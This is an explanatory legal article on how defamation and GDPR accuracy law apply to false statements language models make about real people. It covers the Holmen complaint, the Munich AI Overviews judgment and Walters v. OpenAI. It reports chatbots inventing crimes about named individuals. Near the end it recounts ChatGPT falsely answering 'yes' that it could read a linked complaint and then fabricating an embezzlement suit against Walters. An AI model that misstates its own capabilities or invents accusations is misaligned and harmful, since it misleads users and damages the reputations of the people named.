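# Defamation and data-accuracy law for false statements AI models make about real people

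## How models come to make false statements about people, and which laws apply

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, sometimes generate false claims that a real, named person has committed a crime or fallen into disgrace. Two bodies of law are relevant. Defamation law protects reputation and exists in some form in nearly every country. Data protection law, which is strongest in Europe, requires organisations to keep the information they handle about people accurate. Both predate chatbots, and courts and regulators have been working out how to apply them to this technology since 2023.

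Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with a family, an ordinary job and no public profile, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was, the reply described a man known as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the reply, a court had convicted him of murdering both boys and trying to murder a third son, and had sent him to prison for 21 years. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, quoted the reply in the complaint it filed for him with the Norwegian data protection authority.

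Some of the details in the story were right. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb called the age gap between them "eerily similar" to the one in the story. The 21-year prison sentence was also realistic, since that is the ordinary maximum in Norway. It is unclear where the personal details came from, and they may be a coincidence, since Trondheim is a big city and many Norwegians have three sons. But a neighbour who recognised the town and the family would have some reason to believe the rest. Holmen made the same point in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, saying that some people think "there is no smoke without fire".

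To train a model, a developer (the company that builds it and usually also runs the product in which it answers) feeds an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network predicts the next word well. When a user asks something, the model produces its output by calculating a likely next word, adding it, and repeating the calculation on the longer text. noyb took its description of this process from OpenAI's help pages. The basic procedure does not check whether a finished sentence is true, and the model had no file on Holmen to consult.

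For famous people this works fairly well, because the training text repeats the same facts. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on facts about 200 individuals. For each fact, the test checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to the true value than to false alternatives, across several phrasings of the same prompt. Models had memorised more about people with more web presence, and bigger models had memorised more than smaller ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that models are more likely to make things up about subjects that are rarer in the training data, and that common training methods encourage models to answer even when they are uncertain.

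When a name is unfamiliar, the model has little information about the person, but it has still learned strong patterns for how a paragraph about a Norwegian in the news should read. Private people mostly get into the news because they have suffered or done something terrible. That may be why the Holmen output took the shape it did, though this is a guess about one output. It is more certain that models have the least information about people who have no public record to set against a false story, which is a difficulty for the law.

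### Invention, confusion and misreading

The model invented the Holmen murders. There was no crime, no trial and no article that it could have misread. An output like this, with no basis in any source, is a fabricated statement, commonly called a hallucination. Fabricated statements can come with fabricated evidence. One output contained a false claim that a former student had accused the American law professor Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment, and it cited a Washington Post article of March 2018 as the source. Magnussen and Böhme list both the accusation and the reference as inventions in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*.

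In cases of confusion, by contrast, the model attaches real events to the wrong person. Magnussen and Böhme give the example of an output stating that a Senator Grundy sat in the United States Senate from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838, which merged two senators, Felix and Joseph Grundy, who lived a century apart. That error is obvious, but the one about Brian Hood was much easier to believe. Hood was the whistleblower in a bribery scandal around Australia's Reserve Bank, and a model falsely described him as one of the people convicted over it.

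Many products now search the web before they answer, and the model then writes a summary of the results. The summary can be wrong even when the sources are right. In August 2024 Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search-based assistant, produced false claims that Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, had confessed to child abuse, defrauded widows and escaped from a psychiatric institution. Bernklau had covered all of these cases as a journalist. Copilot also gave his phone number and home address. Magnussen and Böhme classify his case, like Hood's, as an error about someone's role in a real event. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the wording came from retrieved pages and how much from training. But Copilot searches first, so the most likely explanation is that it retrieved accurate articles and attributed the defendants' actions to the reporter.

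When a summary misstates a source, the claimant (the person or organisation that sues or complains) can compare the two, and the developer could in principle have done the same before showing the text to anyone. This isn't possible when the model invents a statement, because there is no source to compare it with. Web search probably reduces invention, and noyb conceded that ChatGPT had become less likely to repeat the Holmen story once OpenAI added web search. But it also creates new chances for the model to misstate what the search finds.

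Many errors about people are more mundane. Magnussen and Böhme sort them into eight types, including wrong places, out-of-date facts and unsupported inferences about character. In December 2024, one model still named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister, almost two years after she resigned. A model can make a false statement without inventing anything, by accurately repeating training text that is out of date.

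### How often models get people wrong

Min and colleagues built FActScore, an early test that splits a model-written biography into single claims and checks each one against a reference source. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recounts that 42% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies had no support. The biographies were of people with Wikipedia pages, so there was a reference source to check against.

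OpenAI's own test, PersonQA, is a set of questions about people with publicly available answers. In a scorecard that Anand (2025) compiled from developers' documents, OpenAI's o1 model answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%; the rest presumably ended without a real answer. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that the hallucination rate was 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. The o3 model attempted more questions than o1, so it gave more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

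These figures are history now. With web browsing on, OpenAI measured error rates between 1.0% and 5.7% on FActScore later in 2025, across five models, with gpt-5-thinking at the low end. For the models of 2026 the published rates are lower still in places, but each developer counts something different:

- xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives the results of an internal test in which a separate grader looks for unsupported or fabricated claims in a single response to a request for information. Grok 4.6 came out at 1.7%, GPT-5.5 at 1.1% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 3.4%. The older Grok 4.5 did better than its successor, at 0.98%.
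- For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed conversations that users had flagged as containing a factual error. It counted whether the new response contained any error, and whether it repeated the one that the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose conversations that invite errors, and it warns against reading the results as the rate in everyday use.
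- AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, looks at what happens when a model lacks the answer. The Decoder reported that Grok 4.20, an earlier xAI model, avoided fabricating 78% of the time, a record at that point. In the other 22% it made something up instead of admitting that it did not know.

A rate near 1% and a rate of 22% can describe equally reliable models, because the first counts errors over all responses and the second only over questions that the model cannot answer. The second rate is more relevant to someone like Holmen, because most models have no information about him.

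*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is a small, unusual test that covers only statements about a person, whereas the three tests above don't separate these from statements about subjects such as chemistry or football. Monperrus, a software researcher in Stockholm, asked models for a biography of himself and marked the false facts by hand, because he knew the answers. Of the 33 models in his results, 13 produced no false facts, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro preview produced four, xAI's Grok 4 produced nine, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b produced at least ten.

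The results cover one man with a long list of publications, so they are weak evidence of error rates in general. The scoring also favours models that write little. The shortest reply came from a model with no errors, and the longest, about eight times as long, came from the model with the most. Monperrus found wrong universities, a wrong birth date, research groups that never existed and prizes that he never won. Several models falsely described him as the winner of a European Research Council grant, an error that hardly injures his reputation.

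Nobody seems to have measured how often models falsely accuse people without a public profile, which is the figure a court or regulator would most like to have. Magnussen and Böhme searched three databases of AI incidents and the complaints that noyb had filed, and found very few documented cases. They suspect that most cases never become public, and they call for a benchmark to measure the rate. Models have clearly become more accurate about facts in general, but it is harder to say how much this has helped private individuals.

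### Defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person or company that is communicated to someone else and harms the subject's reputation. The rules vary by country. In the United States, the claimant, called the plaintiff, generally has to establish six elements. The Holmen output is a useful example for applying them, although Holmen never brought a defamation claim.

A defamation claim requires a statement of fact. "He murdered two of his sons" is one, because a court record can refute it, whereas "he is a cruel person" is mostly opinion. Whether a reader takes chatbot text as a statement of fact at all is a separate dispute. Readers must also be able to tell that the statement refers to the claimant. A full name and a home town are normally enough, though they might not be for someone with a common name like John Smith. Finally, the statement must be false, as the output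 about Holmen was.

Holmen would have difficulty proving publication, which in defamation law means that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. A private letter to a single employer counts. But Holmen typed the question himself, the complaint mentions no other reader, and noyb argued only that the text could do harm if it spread in his community or home town. On those facts a defamation claim would probably fail, however serious the false statement. This problem recurs with chatbots because they write a new text for each user in private. A summary above a page of search results may reach thousands of people, but someone who fears that a chatbot is spreading a false statement about them has to find another person who saw it. They would also have to show that the developer is a publisher, which developers dispute.

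The next element is fault. A private individual in the United States must usually show at least negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. Politicians, celebrities and other public figures must show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice has little to do with spite. Judges developed these tests for editors and reporters, who read a sentence before printing it, but usually no employee of the developer has seen an output before the user does. A notice, meaning a message telling the developer that a particular output about a particular person is false, can change what the developer knew about the next such output.

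The last element is harm. The clearest proof is a lost job or a cancelled contract. Courts have traditionally presumed harm when a statement accuses someone of a serious crime, although American constitutional law restricts that presumption for statements on matters of public concern.

### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data, and Norway also applies it as a member of the European Economic Area. The GDPR has no publication requirement, which largely explains why Holmen complained under it.

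Personal data means any information, true or false, relating to an identified or identifiable living person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a biography, birth date or allegation that no source contains is personal data because it relates to an identifiable person, and that the model's operator is processing it. The law puts its duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. For ChatGPT, noyb named OpenAI's American operating company as the controller.

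The controller must follow the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), which requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date" (quoted in *Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, whether or not anyone has complained. Individuals also have the right to have wrong data about them corrected (rectification, Article 16) and, on certain grounds such as unlawful processing, to have data about them deleted (erasure, Article 17).

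The accuracy principle in data protection law covers much more than defamation does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in Austria in April 2024 over a wrong date of birth, which harms nobody's reputation. The false claim that Monperrus won a grant would count as well. The principle may even cover opinions about a person. *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) argues that it already does and that it should, though some lawyers disagree. If this is right, "he is unfit to be a father" could breach data protection law even where a court would reject a defamation claim because the statement is an opinion.

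The GDPR is narrower in another respect. It protects only living people, so a company falsely linked to a lawsuit has to rely on defamation or a related claim. Several of the leading rulings on AI outputs concern companies or associations, and their conclusions about harm to a business do not automatically apply to an individual like Holmen.

The accuracy principle is also hard to apply to language models. *Beyond Accuracy* points out that the principle assumes someone can find and correct an error, after which it does no more damage. That is a fair assumption for a customer database, where a clerk can change a wrong entry, but a language model has no entry for Holmen. It generates the false text when somebody asks, the text may differ the next time, and accurate training data would not guarantee accurate output. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and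 to "fine-tune" the model (train it further on selected examples) so that its results about Holmen would be accurate. Whether this is achievable for one man among millions is both a technical and a legal question.

The two laws also offer different things to the person who wins:

| | Defamation | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Yes, the usual remedy | Yes, through a court |
| Injunction (an order to stop) | Sometimes; American courts are reluctant | Yes; a regulator can limit or ban the processing |
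| Correction | Courts seldom order one; settlements may include it | Yes, by rectification or erasure |
| Fine | No | Yes, from a regulator |
| Who can use it | Living people and companies | Living people only |
| Who must prove what | In the US, usually the claimant proves all the elements; in England the defendant must prove truth | The controller must be able to show that it complied; a person who wants damages must prove a breach and the harm it caused |

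A fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's entry on the Holmen complaint, but the money goes to the state, so Holmen would receive none of it. However, filing a complaint with a data protection authority is normally free, and the authority investigates it. An American defamation claimant needs a lawyer and enough evidence for a judge to let the case proceed, and the damages may not cover the legal fees.

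## Whether the company running the model counts as the speaker

Before a court considers falsity or harm, it has to decide whether the defendant is legally responsible for the statement. The law treats the author of a statement much more harshly than a company that only carries it. If a Facebook user falsely accuses a neighbour of theft, the neighbour can sue the user, but in the United States cannot sue Meta, which owns Facebook. If Meta's press office published the same accusation, the neighbour could sue Meta as the author. Chatbot outputs fit neither case neatly, since neither the developer's employees nor an outsider wrote, for example, the story about Holmen's sons.

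In the United States, a developer that counts as a host wins the defamation case outright, even if it ignored the claimant's warning about the statement. In Germany, a host loses its protection once it receives a clear enough notice, so the argument there is mostly about how much a claimant has to do before the company must act.

### Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 so that online services could carry other people's posts without answering for all of them. Its central sentence, which the American magazine Reason quotes in an article on chatbots, forbids courts to treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A defendant has to meet three conditions:

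1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service. Websites, apps and search engines all qualify, and a chatbot on a website almost certainly does too.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the information. A defamation claim always does, because publication is one of its elements.
3. The information came from another information content provider.

For chatbots, the dispute is about the word "another" in Section 230. Under the statute, anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information is a provider of it. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes those words in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), from a case about LiveRamp, a company accused of selling files on individuals. The court rejected LiveRamp's Section 230 defence because it held that the company had helped to create the files.

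Courts read "in part" to mean that the defendant contributed materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. If any contribution counted, a website would lose its protection by fixing a user's spelling. In a 2008 case about the housing site Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave the example of a website that receives a message saying someone "did not steal the artwork" and deletes the word "not". The website's edit makes the message defamatory, even though the user wrote the rest of it.

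A faithful quotation clearly passes this test. Suppose a chatbot searches the web, finds a newspaper article that wrongly reports a conviction, and reproduces one sentence with a link. The newspaper provided the information, and the developer has done what a search engine does. The output about Holmen clearly fails the test because no newspaper, blogger or user had ever accused him of murder.

Distorted summaries are closer to the case of the missing "not". The court reporter Martin Bernklau's articles were accurate, and the accusation against him appeared only when Copilot summarised them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a similar error in Battle v. Microsoft, a Maryland case filed in 2023. Bing's summary introduced Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The man sentenced was Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist.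 Each half of the summary may have been true of one of the men, but the word "however" made both halves appear to describe the same person. The case would have been a good test of Section 230, but in October 2024 the court sent it to private arbitration, which may never produce a published ruling.

The right outcome is much less clear when a model accurately summarises a false article, because the falsehood comes from the article but the wording is new. The developer should be protected if the material contribution test depends only on where the falsehood came from, but not if new wording is enough to make the developer a creator.

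### The case for immunity

The best argument for protecting developers is that everything a model produces derives from text that other people wrote. The developer selected the text and trained the model, but it did not write a sentence about Holmen or decide that there should be one. The user chose the subject and asked the question. On this view, a chatbot is an elaborate version of tools that courts already protect, such as search result previews.

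A 2016 ruling helps this argument. Colin O'Kroley searched for himself on Google and found a preview of a legal database in which the end of one entry, about indecency with a minor, ran into the title of his own unrelated case. Anyone reading the preview could have taken him for a sex offender. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held in O'Kroley v. Fastcase that Section 230 protected Google, even though its software had cut the text in a way that created the false impression. Bing's error about Battle is fairly similar, except that Google's software shortened somebody else's text, while Bing's model wrote the sentence that linked the two men.

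Law professor Eugene Volokh wrote *Large Libel Models?*, an early and influential article on the subject. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, he answers the claim that models only remix by observing that people also speak by rearranging words and patterns they have come across, and that this does not excuse them when the result is defamatory. The Daily Journal adds that the remix argument should fail whenever the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot produced it.

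Denying the company immunity seems right for fabricated statements. The "information" in a defamation case is the accusation, and other people supplied only the vocabulary. Immunity would also leave Holmen with nobody to sue, because no one else had made the accusation.

Developers have a better argument when the user asks for the false statement. If someone asks a chatbot to write a news story in which a named politician takes bribes, the user supplies the accusation and the model writes it up. In the Reason article, Goldman and Jess Miers, another law professor, both raise outputs that users induce. A court might well protect the developer there, or at least find that the user was the main author. According to the same article, Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, believes it does not cover ChatGPT. His view is some evidence of what Congress intended, though a legislator's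 later opinion does not bind a court.

This defence can also conflict with a free-speech defence. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favours fitting chatbots into existing speech law, argues that decisions about training data, fine-tuning and guardrails "are themselves expressive speech decisions". That would help a developer claim constitutional free-speech protection. But the more an output expresses the developer's own choices, the harder it is to describe that output as information from another provider.

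### American rulings and bills

The closest American ruling, in Bouck v. Meta, is about advertising. Investors sued over Facebook and Instagram ads that had drawn them into a fraud involving Chinese penny stocks. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. On 24 March 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' input, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". Goldman describes the case in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

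On the same day, in Suddeth v. Meta, the same judge dismissed claims over the same type of fraud, brought by people whom the scammers had falsely shown endorsing the investments. They complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, not that its AI had written them. Section 230 protected Meta for spreading the ads because the scammers alone had created the false content. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* similarly advises platforms that the statute protects them when they deliver users' content neutrally, but may not when their AI tools evaluate it, transform it or generate something new from it.

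Goldman thinks Bouck could be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies verbatim but not text it words itself. On that reading, a developer could be sued even for an accurate summary of a false article. The court did not need to go that far, because the investors alleged that Meta's tool had generated some of the false statements itself.

Bouck is also a weak precedent. It concerns fraud rather than defamation. As Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, point out, the court made no findings of fact; it assumed that the investors' allegations were true and asked whether they would be enough. The investors also lost. Their argument that Meta had helped to create the false statements overcame its Section 230 defense in March, but in June 2026 the judge held that, if the argument was right, the case was really about securities fraud and a federal statute barred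 their state-law claims.

In the defamation cases, developers have relied on defences other than Section 230. OpenAI won Walters v. OpenAI in Georgia in 2025 without a ruling on Section 230. The July 2026 opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) shows that Google did not base its motion to dismiss on it. In Keene v. Google, an Illinois case about AI Overviews, Google argued that the Overviews were not statements of fact and pointed to a disclaimer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), which mentions no Section 230 defence. The companies haven't explained why, but perhaps they expect to lose on Section 230 and want to avoid an adverse precedent while they have other defences.

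*Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, discusses the Starbuck case and takes the position that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Most of the published arguments now support that position, but an appeals court could still disagree.

A developer that raises Section 230 and loses may have to wait a long time to appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, held in California v. Meta that a company cannot immediately appeal when a court denies it immunity. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticises the decision because it exposes services large and small to longer lawsuits over what their users say. The delay helps a claimant suing over a false output, because the case can move on to discovery,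 when each side must hand over documents, before a higher court considers immunity.

Congress could settle the question with one sentence of legislation. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for content their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, Fortune (2025) reported. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune that Hawley acted because he expected courts to stretch Section 230 as far as they could, since some had excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". Bouck suggests that at least one judge is not inclined to extend Section 230 to generated text.

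### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

German courts have addressed the question directly, most fully in LG München I (2026), which the Munich regional court decided on 28 May 2026 (26 O 869/26). The two claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines about technology and history under the name GeraMond.

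On 20 January 2026, a Google search for the name of the business and *Betrugsmasche*, the German for a scam, produced an AI Overview above the results. It began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete suggested *Betrugsmasche* to people who typed the name. Another search on 26 January produced a different Overview that also began with "Yes". Between them, the two texts included claims that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed names to avoid being traced. One described invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that had never happened. Both ended with advice on what readers should do.

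Google's model had confused the publishers with other firms. The main source it linked was a law firm's warning about one of those firms, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand by letter and email to stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still returned a text with similar main points, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The Overviews later changed, and new ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

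#### What Google argued

Google's main defence relied on a distinction in German injunction law between a direct interferer (*unmittelbarer Störer*), which causes harm by its own conduct, and an indirect interferer, which contributes to harm that someone else causes. A court can order either to stop without finding fault. But search engines have long counted as indirect interferers, and as such they have to act only after receiving specific notice of an obvious violation.

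Google argued that an Overview was still a search engine displaying other people's information. It said it had not adopted that information as its own, because the links showed readers where it came from. It also said the violation was not obvious from the notice, because it could not tell whether the publishers were connected to the other firms. It produced bad customer reviews to show that the accusations had some basis. Finally, it argued that there was nothing left to prohibit, because the offending text no longer appeared.

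#### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

The court looked first at how the Overview used its sources. Unlike an ordinary results page, which lists links and short extracts, the Overview answered the question with a yes, arranged the material under its own headings and added recommendations, all in its own words. Google was responsible for the results because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and controlled its algorithms.

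The court gave more weight to the fact that the Overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers to the other firms. Under the precedents, courts should be cautious about finding that a search engine has adopted someone else's content, but even on a strict reading, it would be hard to attribute this content to anyone but Google.

Google relied on a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that search engines have no general duty to check. That court reasoned that nobody could find anything on the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages. LG München I found neither reason convincing for Overviews. It said that people can use the web perfectly well with a list of links, and that Google can discover this kind of error without contacting anyone,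 by comparing its own summary with the pages the summary draws on.

The court also rejected the comparison with autocomplete, because a search suggestion helps someone phrase a question, whereas the Overview gave an answer. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice had held Google responsible in principle for its search suggestions, but only once Google knew of a possible violation.

The court also reasoned that the publishers had no one else to sue, because the websites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim of a false but plausible statement would have had no remedy against anyone. Section 230 immunity would leave Holmen in the same position. The court's argument about remedies may be the hardest for Google to answer on appeal.

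Google argued in court that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that a speaker stays liable even if listeners could have learned the truth through research, and that an Overview would be of little use if users had to check every link.

#### The Digital Services Act

Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. This protection is weaker than Section 230's, which continues to apply after the company has been notified. The court held that Article 6(1) did not protect Google, because Google had done more than store information for users.

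Losing that protection mattered less in this case than the headlines implied. Article 6(4) leaves national courts free to order a host to stop a violation, so the publishers might have obtained an injunction even if the protection had applied. The protection matters more for damages, which the publishers did not seek.

The court also left open whether Google has to examine an Overview only after someone has complained about it, because the publishers had undisputedly complained. Direct liability therefore does not necessarily mean that Google must check every Overview in advance. However, the court refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

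#### What the judgment covers

Google lost most of the case but not all of it. The court refused to prohibit the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. That claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The court also refused to prohibit a statement that appeared in neither Overview and that readers could at most have inferred. Google did have to prove the more damaging claims, and a few bad reviews by unknown customers were not enough. Even if some of the accusations had come from those reviews, Google had made them its own by rewording them. A developer in Germany could therefore be liable for faithfully summarising a false source, which is the situation American law leaves most uncertain.

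Some of the accusations were opinions, which normally have strong constitutional protection. The judges gave these opinions less protection because an algorithm had generated them and they expressed nobody's convictions. Google therefore had to answer for the text as its speaker but received only part of the protection that speakers usually get for their opinions. This combination is slightly uncomfortable, but the opinions also rested on false facts, which would have weakened a human author's defence too.

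The judgment is good but incomplete evidence that the company would count as the speaker when the false statement is about an individual. It is an interim injunction, which a court grants on provisional evidence such as a sworn statement, and it awards no damages. The claimants were companies, so the GDPR did not apply. The court's reasons for treating the Overview as Google's own content would apply equally to an output about a private person. But the court noted that the GDPR in principle takes priority over national law, so someone like Holmen might have to rely on the GDPR's right to erasure instead.

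Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal the German ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Until a higher court rules, the injunction reflects one regional court's view. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000, and the regional court declined to limit the order to Germany.

### The Campact order and other German rulings

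Eight months earlier, a Hamburg court had reached a similar result in a much shorter decision. On 6 August 2025, the account of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. According to the list, Campact, a campaigning association, got a high share of its income from federal funds. Campact said that it received no state money, directly or indirectly.

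In an order of 23 September 2025, LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited xAI from repeating the claim. The court held that the company was responsible for the posts as operator of the account and had adopted them as its own by presenting them there. It made no difference that an AI wrote the posts, and users had, if anything, more reason to take them as fact because Grok described its own statements as fact-based.

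The order settles little by itself, because the court gave only a few sentences of reasons on authorship and held no hearing, and xAI, though it had a chance to respond, offered nothing on whether the claim was true. Like the Munich judgment, the order concerns an organisation. It also concerns a public post under Grok's name, which fits the phrase "presenting a statement on an account" better than a private chat does. For private chats, the Munich court's reasoning about who composed the text is more useful.

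Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, adds two more rulings to these and sees them all converging. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for AI Overviews under competition law. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on the law of unfair competition and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

The Frankfurt case comes closest to a ruling in the other direction, because Google won it. An association of doctors had complained about an Overview on a surgical procedure, and the court found that the text, read as a whole, was not wrong. Google therefore won on accuracy, not because it was a mere host. The rulings do show some of the convergence Vetrugno describes, but there are only four, they were made under different statutes, and two came from interim proceedings about organisations' reputations.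 The Hamm appeal may give Germany's highest civil court its first chance to decide who counts as the speaker of a model's output, though the case concerns unfair competition, not reputation.

### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many companies, usually called deployers, put another company's model into their own product. A news site, for example, might offer readers a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. The law firm Morrison Foerster asks whether the output in such cases is the speech of the developer or the deployer.

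Under Section 230, the deployer has a better argument than the developer because it can say that the false statement came from another provider, the developer. But the statute also treats anyone responsible "in part" for creating content as a provider of it, and most deployers contribute something. They write standing instructions for the model, supply it with documents and decide what it may discuss. A site that only passes questions to a general chatbot and displays the replies has done little to create a false accusation. If an app instructs the model to list warning signs about job applicants, however, it would have trouble denying partial responsibility when the model invents a conviction.

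A developer is not shielded from liability just because another company stands between it and the reader. In Bouck, scammers chose the message and placed the ads, but Meta still had to face the claim that its tool had created part of the ads. Baran and colleagues think the ruling could make it easier to sue companies that supply generative tools to advertisers. Companies that supply models to news sites or recruitment firms have reason to think it could make them easier to sue too.

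German law offers deployers less protection. The Munich judges relied on the facts that Google both offered the AI to users and controlled its algorithms, whereas a deployer only offers the AI to users. The Hamburg court, however, considered only who operated the account and presented the statement there. If a company shows a model's answers on its own site under its own name, a German court is likely to treat them as the company's own statements, regardless of who trained the model.

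### Users who repeat an output

A person who repeats a defamatory statement is normally as liable as the one who first made it. If a neighbour had asked ChatGPT about Holmen and emailed the story to his employer, the neighbour would legally have published it. In the US, Holmen would still have to show at least negligence. That would probably be easier against a journalist who printed the story unchecked than against a frightened neighbour.

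On the internet, however, Section 230 protects the "user" of a service as well as its provider. In Barrett v. Rosenthal (2006), the Supreme Court of California applied this to a woman who had posted someone else's article to online newsgroups. A user who pastes an unaltered output into a social media post can likewise argue that the developer provided the content. The more firmly courts treat the developer as the author of an output, the safer the users who copy it become. If courts instead decided that the prompt made the user the author, the user would bear the full legal risk of copying the output.

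Section 230 doesn't protect users from liability for content they help create. Someone who adds "I always suspected him" to the Holmen story, or who deliberately prompts a model for a false accusation and posts the result, has helped create the defamatory content. Section 230 also doesn't cover printed newspapers or in-person conversations. In Germany, the Munich and Hamburg courts prohibited the companies from asserting or spreading the statements, and a claimant could seek the same order against a user who passes one on.

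A user who repeats the output does further damage to someone in Holmen's position, but also provides proof that another person read it, which Holmen's complaint lacked.

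## Whether readers take the output as fact, and what disclaimers change

A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as asserting facts about the claimant. Nearly every chatbot carries a disclaimer that its outputs may be wrong, and developers argue that someone who has seen it can't reasonably treat the text as fact. They can make this argument even if a court treats the developer as the speaker. If courts accepted it without limits, hardly any defamation claim over a chatbot's output could succeed.

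The main ruling on this question is Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia court decided on 19 May 2025. OpenAI won, partly because of its disclaimers. But the only person who read the false statement was unusually well placed to recognise that it was false, so the ruling is limited evidence of how ordinary readers would take such a statement.

### The reasonable reader

In Georgia, a claimant must show that a reader could reasonably have understood the words as describing "actual facts about the plaintiff". Other American states have similar rules, which protect satire and exaggeration. In the 1980s, Hustler magazine printed a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have taken the story as fact. The television host Rachel Maddow later said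 that a rival network "really literally is paid Russian propaganda", and a federal appeals court held that reasonable viewers would not take this as a claim of objective fact.

In both cases, the words or their setting warned the audience. A chatbot's fabricated statement usually carries no such signal, because it is detailed and written in the same sober tone as a true one. Developers therefore have to rely on signals outside the statement, such as a disclaimer under the text box, the terms of use, and what the user already knows about chatbots.

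A court can imagine an ordinary reader of a newspaper article because thousands of people read it, but a private chat may have only one reader. The court then has to decide how much of that person's own knowledge the reasonable reader should have, and this mattered greatly in Walters.

### How ChatGPT came to accuse Mark Walters

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio shows about gun rights. His friend Frederick Riehl edits the gun news website AmmoLand.com. In 2023 Riehl was also on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation for which Walters is a spokesman. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued Robert Ferguson, then the attorney general of Washington State, over his office's investigation of the foundation. Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, and decided to have ChatGPT summarise the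 complaint.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what happened from the chat logs. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then opened a new chat and pasted only the document's web address. His version of ChatGPT had no internet connection, and the reply stated that it could not "read or retrieve any documents". When Riehl entered the address again, the reply contained an apology and a summary of a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation, with no mention of the attorney general. Riehl asked again whether ChatGPT could read the file. The reply began with "yes" and named the defendant as Mark Walters.

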